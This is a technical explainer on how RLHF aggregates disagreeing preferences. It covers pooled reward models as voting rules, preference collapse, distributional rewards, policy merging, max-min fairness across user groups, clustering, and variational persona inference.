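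Preprocessing can change the winner too. Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority choice. In the example, A wins both of its majority contests, so training on majority labels would put A first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of rivals they beat. This seemingly routine data cleaning replaces one voting rule with another and discards the 40% before training begins.

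### From a small lead to a single answer

For A and B alone, a 60/40 split gives a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the odds of A under the best policy are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces the 60/40 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A about 98% of the time.

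With C included, the same $\beta = 0.1$ produces a policy that gives B more than 95% of the time. The pooled reward model scores B, the compromise, highest, and the policy's answers then show little sign that the personas disagreed.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences even if the reward model represents them perfectly. More careful optimization wouldn't help, because the concentrated policy is the exact optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reaches a similar conclusion about weak KL penalties, even with a version of the KL divergence that many researchers expect to preserve variety.

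The starting model is a second source of bias. When 60% of personas prefer A, even with $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A 93% of the time if the starting model gives it nine times out of ten, but only 14% of the time if the starting model gives it one time in ten. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that the model often assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer. The reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even.

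That finding is weaker evidence about opinions than it may seem. A long answer has a much lower probability than a short one because it contains more words, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the imbalance. Comparing two individual answers also doesn't measure how common a view is, which is the combined probability of all the ways to express it.

### What preference matching restores

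Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so its odds between any two answers equal those in the Bradley-Terry model. A 60/40 preference between A and B stays 60/40, whatever the starting model favored. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based on the policy's probabilities preserves these odds, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum.

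The method produced gibberish when applied directly, because most strings of words are meaningless and the reward model had never learned to score them low enough. For OPT-1.3B, a small language model, perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard method. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the new term only for answers to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

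The measure of success was how far the policy's odds between two answers were from the reward model's. At best, the modified method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) for OPT-1.3B. In the other settings, the best reduction was between 13% and 26%. The modified method's policies also had lower entropy than the standard ones in every setting, so by that measure their answers were less varied, even though the method is meant to preserve variety.

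Even perfect matching would only restore the reward model's probabilities. In the three-answer example, the matched policy would give A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, whereas the personas' first choices are 60% A, 40% B and no C. The method can undo the distortion from policy training, but it can't recover the original distribution, which was lost in pooling. The target also depends on $\beta$ in these experiments, because Xiao and colleagues divided the learned reward by $\beta$ before matching it. At $\beta = 0.1$, this turns a 60/40 preference into 98/2.

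Doing without scores doesn't solve the problem either. Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy directly on pairwise win rates, aiming for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. This avoids forcing the preferences into a single ranking. But in the example, a majority prefers A to each of its rivals, so the optimal mix is A every time, and the 40% never get the answer they prefer. The mix contains several answers only when no single answer beats all the others. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that methods of this family can't match preferences exactly if their payoffs are a smooth function of the win rates.

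### How much people care

Borda count also doesn't always pick the answer with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average value across personas. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The minority who need the grant care about it a great deal, so mentioning it has the higher expected utility. But the majority wins more comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

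The pooled model doesn't always follow the majority, as a case constructed by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. One answer is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. A second is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, all of whom value the first at 0. A third is worth 2 to everyone. The first answer has the highest expected utility, at 6 compared with 2.8 and 2, and a 60% majority prefers it to each of the others. But the second has the highest Borda count, because 90% of people prefer it to the third, so the pooled model ranks it first.

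For each persona, Borda count records the share of other answers that a given answer beats, then averages those shares across personas. An answer's score is therefore the same whether a persona finds it slightly better than every other answer or vastly better. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as purely a defect, because a rule that gave full weight to intensity could let a small group with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

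A developer who prefers expected utility can't recover it from the comparisons anyway. For example, half the personas in one population might value B three points above A, while the other half value it one point below. In a second population, half might value B one point above A and half three points below. If everyone picks their favorite, the comparisons split 50/50 in both populations, so no training method can tell the two apart from this data, even though B is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

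### An incentive to misreport

Because C affects the contest between A and B, people can gain by lying about C. Suppose the 60% who favor A report that they prefer C to B. A's total stays at 1.2, B's drops from 1.4 to 0.8, and C's rises to 1.0, so A wins. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of this group lied. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of Borda count. Most voting rules have some version of it, so switching to another rule wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive to lie.

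Whoever supplies the persona profiles, or the survey answers behind them, has an incentive to misreport preferences, while the AI judge playing a persona has no stake in the outcome. For example, if an advocacy group knew that its members' answers would become training data, it could ask them to exaggerate their dislike of the most popular compromise.

### Learning a distribution of scores

A pooled reward model should at least give similar scores to two answers that divide people evenly, but in practice it seems to fail even at this. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers, and found substantial disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement came from differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, or from ambiguous requests, and not from mistakes by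 the people judging. Bradley-Terry models trained on these data favored one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority choice made the models less confident overall but didn't fix this problem.

This is consistent with the averaging result, which concerns a pair with many comparisons. Here each pair had only three to five labels. For a new pair, the reward model has to infer from the text alone that people would disagree, and an ordinary reward model has no separate output for disagreement.

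Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, which has two versions. In both, the reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each answer, meant to cover the range of values that different people would assign.

In the mean-variance version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(y)$ (not to be confused with the logistic function). The loss for a comparison in which $y_w$ beat $y_l$ is

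$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_w) - \mu(y_l)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y_w)^2 + \sigma(y_l)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction shrinks as the spread grows, so a divisive answer can have a high mean without a prediction that it will nearly always win. Training can detect the spread because a divisive answer loses to mediocre answers, and beats excellent ones, more often than its mean alone would predict.

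The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1, so it can represent two separate camps with one peak near the bottom of the scale and another near the top. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for the winner exceeds one drawn for the loser, with ties counting half.

To summarize how much disagreement a dataset contains, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a measure of explained variance:

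$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

The numerator is the variation in average score between answers, and the last term is the average spread of scores for a single answer. A value near 1 means the text of an answer almost determines its score. A low value means something outside the text matters, such as who is judging.

### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

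The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A model trained on both parts without criterion labels is like one trained on two personas without persona labels. At first the models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because the harmlessness part consisted mostly of provocative questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The new labels also added noise, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the original raters only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion.

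As expected, explained variance was lower on the mixture than on either dataset alone. It was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture for the mean-variance version, and 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the categorical version. The drop is clear within each version, but the absolute values are hard to interpret because 0.53 indicates mixed criteria in the mean-variance version and a single criterion in the categorical one. Careless labels would also lower explained variance.

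Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one. They also measured the models' accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
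| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

An answer's cautious score is the value that only 1% of its score distribution falls below. A harmful but helpful answer scores high by one criterion and low by the other, so its distribution is wide and its cautious score is low. Learning the distribution helped only when the score penalized disagreement. With average scores, both versions ranked the harmful answer first more often than the standard model did.

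The same penalty would be a strange choice for personas. It makes sense when one criterion should act as a veto, as harmlessness arguably should. For personas that disagree about car-free streets, it would lower the scores of the most disputed positions and push the policy further toward the compromise. The experiment also stopped at the reward models, so it doesn't show what a policy trained on cautious scores would write.

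Zhang and colleagues tested distributional rewards on disagreement between real people. Their models distinguished response pairs that divided people from pairs people agreed on better than standard reward models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

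Neither method shows which personas hold which view. If the scores for answers A and C are both widely spread, the same personas may like both answers, or each answer may have its own supporters. The losses treat the two scores in a comparison as independent draws, which discards any link between a persona's scores for the two answers. A developer could use the spread to find questions that need several answers, but not to decide which answer to give the delivery driver.

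Recovering the camps requires knowing which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe results for simplified reward models showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population where everyone is indifferent from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preference types. A persona label shows which choices came from the same persona, but the pooled model discards it.

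### When pooling is harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues give one set of conditions under which the pooled ranking agrees with expected utility. Each persona's value for an answer is treated as a shared average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the pooled model ranks answers by their average value, apart from some unusual distributions. Occasional slips and small quirks of taste may roughly meet these conditions. The car-free streets example doesn't, because the personas who dislike A also like C more than the others do, and a policy for everyone has to favor one of two organized positions.

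Pooling is also mostly harmless if personas agree on the ranking and differ only in how strongly they feel. In the ideal case, an answer that everyone prefers always gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues warn that this guarantee can fail for real reward models, which compute all their scores from shared parameters. For a simple linear reward model, researchers have constructed cases where training reverses a unanimous preference to fit other comparisons better.

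High reward accuracy on a dataset like PERSONA doesn't show that pooling was harmless, because none of the dataset's pairs compare one persona's preferred answer with another's.

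## A separate reward model for each group

A developer who doesn't want one score for everyone can train a separate reward model for each preference or group. Each answer then has several scores, and the developer still has to choose whether to train one policy per score, blend those policies, or train a single policy that treats every group acceptably.

### Six preferences, six policies

In *Personalized Soups*, an early use of GPT-4 to label comparisons under declared preferences, Jang and colleagues wrote six one-sentence preferences in three opposing pairs:

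- **Expertise:** an answer that a child in elementary school could follow, or one that only a PhD student in the field could.
- **Informativeness:** a short answer, or one with all the background.
- **Style:** a friendly and funny answer, or an unfriendly one.

A simulated user takes one side of each pair, which makes eight combinations.

For each of 10,000 prompts, the language model Tulu-30B wrote two answers that followed a given preference, and GPT-4 picked the one that followed it better. The reward model for that preference also learned to rank both answers above a neutral one, and the neutral one above an answer that went against the preference. Jang and colleagues assumed these additional rankings and used GPT-4 only to compare the two answers that followed the preference.

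They then trained copies of a smaller model, Tulu-7B, with reinforcement learning, one for each preference. To serve a user who wants simple, short and friendly answers, they average the parameters $\theta$ of the three matching policies:

$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

Merging the policies takes no further training and never combines opposites, such as the short and the detailed policy. It combines one person's preferences, while disagreements between people stay in the separate policies.

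The alternative, which Jang and colleagues call P-MORL (prompted multi-objective reinforcement learning), is a single policy that is given the three preferences in its prompt. During training, a reward model scores each answer once per preference, and the policy learns from the average. Training has to cover every combination of preferences. Ten opposing pairs would produce 1,024 combinations, while merging would require training only 20 policies.

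Jang and colleagues compared six methods on 50 prompts for each combination. A judge compared two answers separately on expertise, informativeness and style, and the answer that was better on more of these criteria won. GPT-4 judged 400 comparisons for each pair of methods, and 24 crowd workers judged 240. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

| Method | GPT-4 | Human judges, published | Human judges, from raw counts |
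|---|---|---|---|
| Merged policies | 55.2% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| One prompted policy (P-MORL) | 52.5% | 58.7% | 57.2% |
| Imitating the answers GPT-4 chose | 53.0% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

GPT-4 favored merging, while the human judges favored the prompted policy. Several of the human percentages that Jang and colleagues published don't match their win counts, so the last column is calculated from the counts. By those counts, plain imitation does as well as the prompted policy.

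The direct comparison of merging and P-MORL was also close. GPT-4 preferred the merged policies by 174 wins to 154, and the human judges preferred P-MORL by 86 to 67, with 87 ties. If the methods were equally good, splits at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time for GPT-4 and 15% for the human judges. The experiment shows that merging gives up little while needing much less training to extend, but not which method is better. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, they trained two new policies for merging and retrained P-MORL on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the merged policies in 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

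Ordinary RLHF did best when GPT-4 judged the overall quality of the answers and ignored these preferences. One merged policy, set to be simple, detailed and sassy, answered a question about bananas with an invented story about ancient Greeks and Romans using them to send love letters. All the preferences concern the form of an answer rather than its position on a question like car-free streets, so the results are evidence only that style can be steered.

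### Inferring the merging weights from choices

Users of merged policies have to express their preferences as numerical weights, which most people can't do. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers the weights from a persona's comparisons, using a method called Bayesian pairwise merging.

They start with a library of policies, each trained to do well on one reward. There are 29 for summarizing radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories. For each comparison, they calculate how much the first answer leads on every reward, then rescale these leads so that the largest has size 1. If $d$ is the resulting list of leads and $w$ the persona's unknown weights, the model assumes

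$$P(\text{persona prefers the first answer}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\tau}\right)$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means more consistent choices. Suppose the first of two stories leads by 1 on clarity and trails by 0.5 on vividness. A persona with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and $\tau = 0.5$ prefers it with probability $\sigma(0.55/0.5)$, or 75%.

Many sets of weights could explain a handful of choices. The method therefore starts from a prior distribution centered on equal weights, updates it with the persona's choices, and uses the average of the updated distribution as the merging weights. A persona with no recorded choices gets an equal merge of the whole library.

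Shen and colleagues had language models play the personas, both to supply the choices and to judge the results on new inputs. These are the shares of decided comparisons that Bayesian pairwise merging won after 100 choices per persona:

| Compared with | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Merge with maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
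| A DPO policy trained for the persona | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

The personas' choices clearly contain useful information, and the method beat an equal merge with as few as ten choices. But the personas usually preferred a merge with no prior, whose weights made their recorded choices as probable as possible. This is probably because the prior pulls the weights toward equality, which makes the merged policy less distinctive. Shen and colleagues show that their weights vary less between samples of a persona's choices, which is an advantage, but a reader of the answers wouldn't notice it.

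Shen and colleagues can prove that the merged policy is optimal only by assuming that the weights describing what a persona values are also the best weights for averaging parameters, which isn't necessarily true. Training a policy for each persona avoids that assumption. After 500 choices, DPO policies still won 84% of the caption comparisons, about half of the story comparisons and 42% of the summary comparisons.

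In six pairs of contrasting personas, each persona preferred the policy fitted to its own choices. In the only human check, one of the researchers judged answers while following two persona descriptions.

### What a shared reward costs a minority

Both merging methods give each user a different policy. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for one policy that is fair to several groups. It begins with a lower bound on the harm a pooled reward model does to a group.

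They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \phi \cdot \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists the features of an answer and $\phi$ their weights. If $\phi^*$ are the weights learned from everyone and $\phi_u^*$ those that fit group $u$, then

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data, so the bound grows as the group gets smaller. $D$ is the largest possible length of the feature list and only sets the scale. $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities, which for a single comparison is the difference between the groups' probabilities of preferring the first answer. With more groups, it is the distance from $u$ to some other group, minus the largest distance from that other group to any of the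 rest. The bound applies only if $\epsilon$ is positive.

Suppose six sevenths of users choose the simpler answer 90% of the time and the rest choose it 10% of the time. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.8, and $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is 0.69 for the minority and 0.11 for the majority. The pooled model averages choices, so its probability is 79%, which differs from each group's choice probability by these same amounts.

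A second bound concerns the policy. The alignment gap is the difference between what a group gets from its own best policy and what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled reward, both measured by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\text{gap}(u) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon^2\big(1-\eta(u)\big)^2}{D^2}$$

Chakraborty and colleagues omit the squares on $\epsilon$ and $1-\eta(u)$ in the last fraction, but their derivation squares the difference in weights, so both terms should be squared. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller $\beta$) raises the bound because it lets the policy optimize the wrong reward more strongly. The number $\lambda_\psi$ is positive only if every change in the weights changes some answer's score.

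$L_\pi$ makes the guarantee weak. It equals $1/c$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the probability of any answer. A language model gives any particular long answer a tiny probability, so $L_\pi$ is huge and the guaranteed gap is close to zero. The theorem therefore shows which groups lose out, but little about how much they lose.

This result is narrower than the impossibility result for single-reward alignment that Chakraborty and colleagues call it. It covers only rewards that don't take the group as input, so the proof doesn't rule out a reward model conditioned on the group. But fitting several rewards doesn't remove the gap for a shared policy, because no single policy can be ideal for two groups whose ideal policies differ.

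### Sorting users into groups

When nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the choices. They use a form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting a model with unobserved categories:

1. Start with several different reward models, one for each group that the developer expects to find.
2. For each user, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to the user's recorded choices. Assign the user to the model with the highest product.
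3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the users assigned to it, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Repeat the assignment and the refitting until the groups stop changing.

Suppose a user has made five choices. One reward model gives each choice a probability of 0.8, and the other gives each 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities gives $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ for the first model and $0.3^5 \approx 0.002$ for the second, so the user joins the first model's group. The five choices favor that group by about 135 to 1, compared with less than 3 to 1 for a single choice.

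Standard expectation-maximization would split this user's weight between the groups, 99.3% to one and 0.7% to the other if both groups are equally large. Chakraborty and colleagues assign the whole user to one group, which is simpler but treats a 51% probability of belonging to that group the same as a 99% probability. In either version, if the refitting is exact, no round makes the fit worse. The process can still settle on a poor grouping, so running it from several starting points is sensible.

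### Putting the worst-off group first

The next step is to train one policy on several rewards. Suppose there are two possible answers and two groups:

| | Group 1 (90% of users) | Group 2 (10% of users) | Average over users | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| Answer Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Averaging picks X. The max-min objective looks only at the group that fares worst, so it picks Y:

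$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Chakraborty and colleagues take this from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off members. In training, they estimate every group's average reward under the current policy, pick the group with the lowest, update the policy to raise that group's reward, and repeat.

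Group size doesn't affect the choice. Y would win even if the second group were one user in a million, although it would give everyone else 0.3 less reward. Whether that is fair is a question about values. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues instead that a single policy should maximize the average reward across types of users.

The minimum also compares rewards between groups, so the arbitrary constant in each group's scores now matters. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores may mean that the group never again counts as the worst off. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, a method for combining finished policies, therefore adjust each reward before taking the minimum:

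$$\tilde r_u(x,y) = r_u(x,y) - \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\big[e^{\,r_u(x,y')/\beta}\big]$$

An added constant appears in both terms and cancels. The developer still has to assume that a one-point difference matters equally to both groups.

### Elementary and expert answers

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on movie reviews written by GPT-2, an early language model. In the training data, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. It was possible to satisfy both groups because their preferences don't conflict.

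The larger experiment used preferences that do conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues state that they use the *Personalized Soups* dataset. GPT-4 simulates the users with the same six preference sentences, and each preference has 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. For the expertise pair, Chakraborty and colleagues varied the numbers of users who wanted elementary-level answers (the majority) and expert-level answers. They measured the reward accuracy of a pooled model, then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the untrained Tulu2-7B.

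| Training | Reward accuracy, elementary | Reward accuracy, expert | Policy's win rate, elementary | Policy's win rate, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to push accuracy for the minority below chance. A developer could easily miss this by testing on data with the same mix as the training data. At 10:1, Chakraborty and colleagues report a total accuracy of 56.8%, which is the unweighted average of the two groups' accuracies. On test data with a 10:1 mix, total accuracy would have been about 69%, slightly higher than the 68.6% for the balanced mix.

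The max-min policy did better than the untrained model for both groups, and the other two pairs of preferences gave similar results. Against the 10:1 pooled policies, the minority's win rate rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting the groups on an even mix of users, so the balanced pooled policy, which was also trained on an even mix, is a fairer comparison. Averaged over all six preferences, max-min wins 56.9% of comparisons and the balanced pooled policy wins 54.0%. Most of the advantage over the 10:1 policies may therefore come from balanced data, which a developer could also get by reweighting the records. All the win rates come from the same 50 prompts, so the three-point difference could be due to chance.

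After four rounds, every user was in the right group. This was an easy case because all the users in a group were GPT-4 with the same one-sentence instruction, and the two groups' instructions were opposites. Real people may be harder to sort, since someone who prefers simple explanations of medicine may want expert ones about their own job.

It is also odd that one policy can please both an elementary school student and someone who wants answers only a PhD student would understand. In the win rates, each group preferred the policy to the untrained model, which is easy to beat. Chakraborty and colleagues did not compare the shared policy with a separate policy for each group, so the experiment doesn't measure how much either group lost by sharing one.

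### One policy for everyone

The main weakness of the max-min method is that it learns the groups' different rewards and then trains a single policy that doesn't know which group is asking. Wang and colleagues prove what this policy looks like with their adjusted rewards. If $\pi_u$ is the best policy for group $u$ alone, the max-min policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \prod_u \pi_u(y\mid x)^{\lambda_u}$$

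with weights $\lambda_u$ that add up to one. Multiplying probabilities favors answers that every group finds tolerable. Say one group's own policy answers the car-free streets question with broad expansion 58% of the time, exemptions 40% and current access for cars 2%. The other group's policy has the first and last figures swapped. The weights are then equal, and the combined policy recommends exemptions 65% of the time, more often than either group's own policy does. Each group's favorite falls from 58% to about 17%. The pooled reward model in the earlier example of the 60/40 split also favored the compromise, so max-min training can end up in much the same place by a fairer route.

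If everyone will read the same answer, as on a city's website, the developer may want a good compromise. If users can get different answers, the developer can keep the groups and drop the max-min step. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) sorts users into groups in much the same way, then trains a policy for each group. This serves both groups in the example if the system knows which group a user belongs to.

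Later comparisons also cast doubt on how well max-min training protects the worst-off. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous, with either a weak or a strong KL penalty. For each policy, they looked at the criterion with the lowest win rate against the starting model.

| Method | Lowest win rate, weak penalty | Lowest win rate, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
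| Equal merge of three policies | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

Averaging the parameters of three policies did at least as well as max-min reinforcement learning. The max-min policy relied on publicly available reward models while the other methods used DPO policies, so the difference may partly reflect worse rewards. *APPA* (2026), which presents a method for groups that keep their preference data to themselves, tested policies on survey questions from different countries. Training on the lowest group reward gave even results across groups, but results can become even because the other groups do worse. The worst-off group did better when training adjusted the weights of all groups as it went along.

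### How many groups

The developer has to choose the number of groups in advance. People who disagree still share a reward model if there are too few groups, and each model has little data if there are too many. Chakraborty and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on *Personalized Soups* data because they built the dataset from two groups and fitted two models.

A reasonable way to choose the number of groups is to try several numbers and keep the one that best predicts choices the models haven't seen, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) does with a nearly identical procedure. The chosen number is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the groups exist. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) argues that choices between two answers can be insufficient to tell different populations apart, and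 recommends using preferences among three answers.

Fixed groups also assume that people who agree on one topic agree on the others. The retiree may side with cyclists about streets and with the delivery driver about parking fees. *MiCRo* (2025) relaxes this by letting the weight of each group's reward model depend on the prompt:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

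Here $\alpha_k(x)$ is the weight of reward model $k$ for prompt $x$, and the weights add up to one. The developer still chooses the number of reward models.

### When the persona is already known

Persona-labeled comparisons already contain the information that clustering is supposed to recover. If the relevant groups are countries, the developer can train one reward model per country. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also prioritizes the worst-off group, without clustering. It puts the known group into the prompt and gives more weight in training to groups that are doing badly. Because the group is in the prompt, the policy can respond differently to each group instead of giving everyone the same compromise.

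The developer could train one reward model per persona. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared this approach with seven other methods on three datasets, including the one from *Personalized Soups*. Separate models ranked second overall in reward accuracy, and a method that also learned from other users improved on them by up to 6%. In one dataset, the majority vote matched one simulated user's preferences only 33% of the time. That user's own model predicted their choices successfully, but the model trained on pooled data did not.

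These results depend on the data. The datasets each had five to eight users and between 53,000 and 333,000 records. Users disagree on nearly every comparison in the *Personalized Soups* data, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its deliberately opposed preferences. On summaries of Reddit posts, where people provided the labels and disagreed on about half of the comparisons, nearly all the methods performed about equally well.

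Separate models can also lose abilities that everyone needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model with good scores on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. Those scores fell by up to 20% after training on the two datasets with simulated users, but hardly changed after training on the Reddit summaries.

Clustering makes more sense when there is little data per persona. Each persona in PERSONA has only 100 training pairs, and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that a separate model for each user performs poorly because it can't learn from other users' data. Grouping 50 similar personas would give their shared model 5,000 pairs. In a robotics experiment, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) found that sorting users into groups while fitting the groups' rewards worked better with sparse feedback than fitting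 a model for each user and then grouping the users. Clusters based on people's choices can also separate people who would be grouped together by country.

The drawback is that everyone in a cluster gets the same scores, and a new persona has to fit into one of the existing clusters. Dong and colleagues tried a related approach, giving each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user. This predicted the new users' choices only marginally better than the pooled model.

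## Inferring a hidden persona variable from a few choices

A developer can give each persona its own position in a continuous space instead of sorting personas into groups. Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced a method for this, variational preference learning (VPL), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. VPL jointly trains an encoder, which turns several choices by one persona into a latent variable $z$, and a single reward model, which scores answers given $z$. The reward model learns from every persona's data, and a new persona doesn't have to fit into an existing group.

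### How VPL works

Suppose the retiree has compared eight pairs of answers to other questions about her city. The encoder reads these comparisons, $C_p$, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in $z$. Together they define a distribution $q(z\mid C_p)$, which should be narrow if her choices reveal her tastes clearly and wide if they don't. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes conditional on $z$:

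$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big)$$

Nobody knows the retiree's true $z$, so the exact probability of her choices is an average over every possible $z$, which is too expensive to compute. VPL instead maximizes the following quantity, averaged over personas:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_p)}\Big[\sum_i \log P(y_w^i \succ y_l^i \mid x^i, z)\Big] - \beta_z\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C_p)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

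With $\beta_z = 1$, this objective never exceeds the logarithm of the exact probability, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum for that logarithm. The first term is high when values of $z$ drawn from the persona's distribution make its choices probable, so training pushes the encoder to put useful information into $z$. The second term penalizes the distance between the persona's distribution and a prior $p(z)$, a bell curve that describes all personas before anyone has seen their choices. This penalty discourages the encoder from memorizing each persona by placing it in its own remote region of the space.

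Suppose $z$ is a single number and the reward for closing more streets is $2z$ points higher than the reward for the alternative. At $z = 0$, either choice has a probability of 50%. If the encoder gives the retiree a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, each choice in favor of closing streets adds about 0.51 to the first term. With a standard normal prior and $\beta_z = 1$, the second term lowers the total by 0.82, so it takes two such choices to outweigh the reduction.

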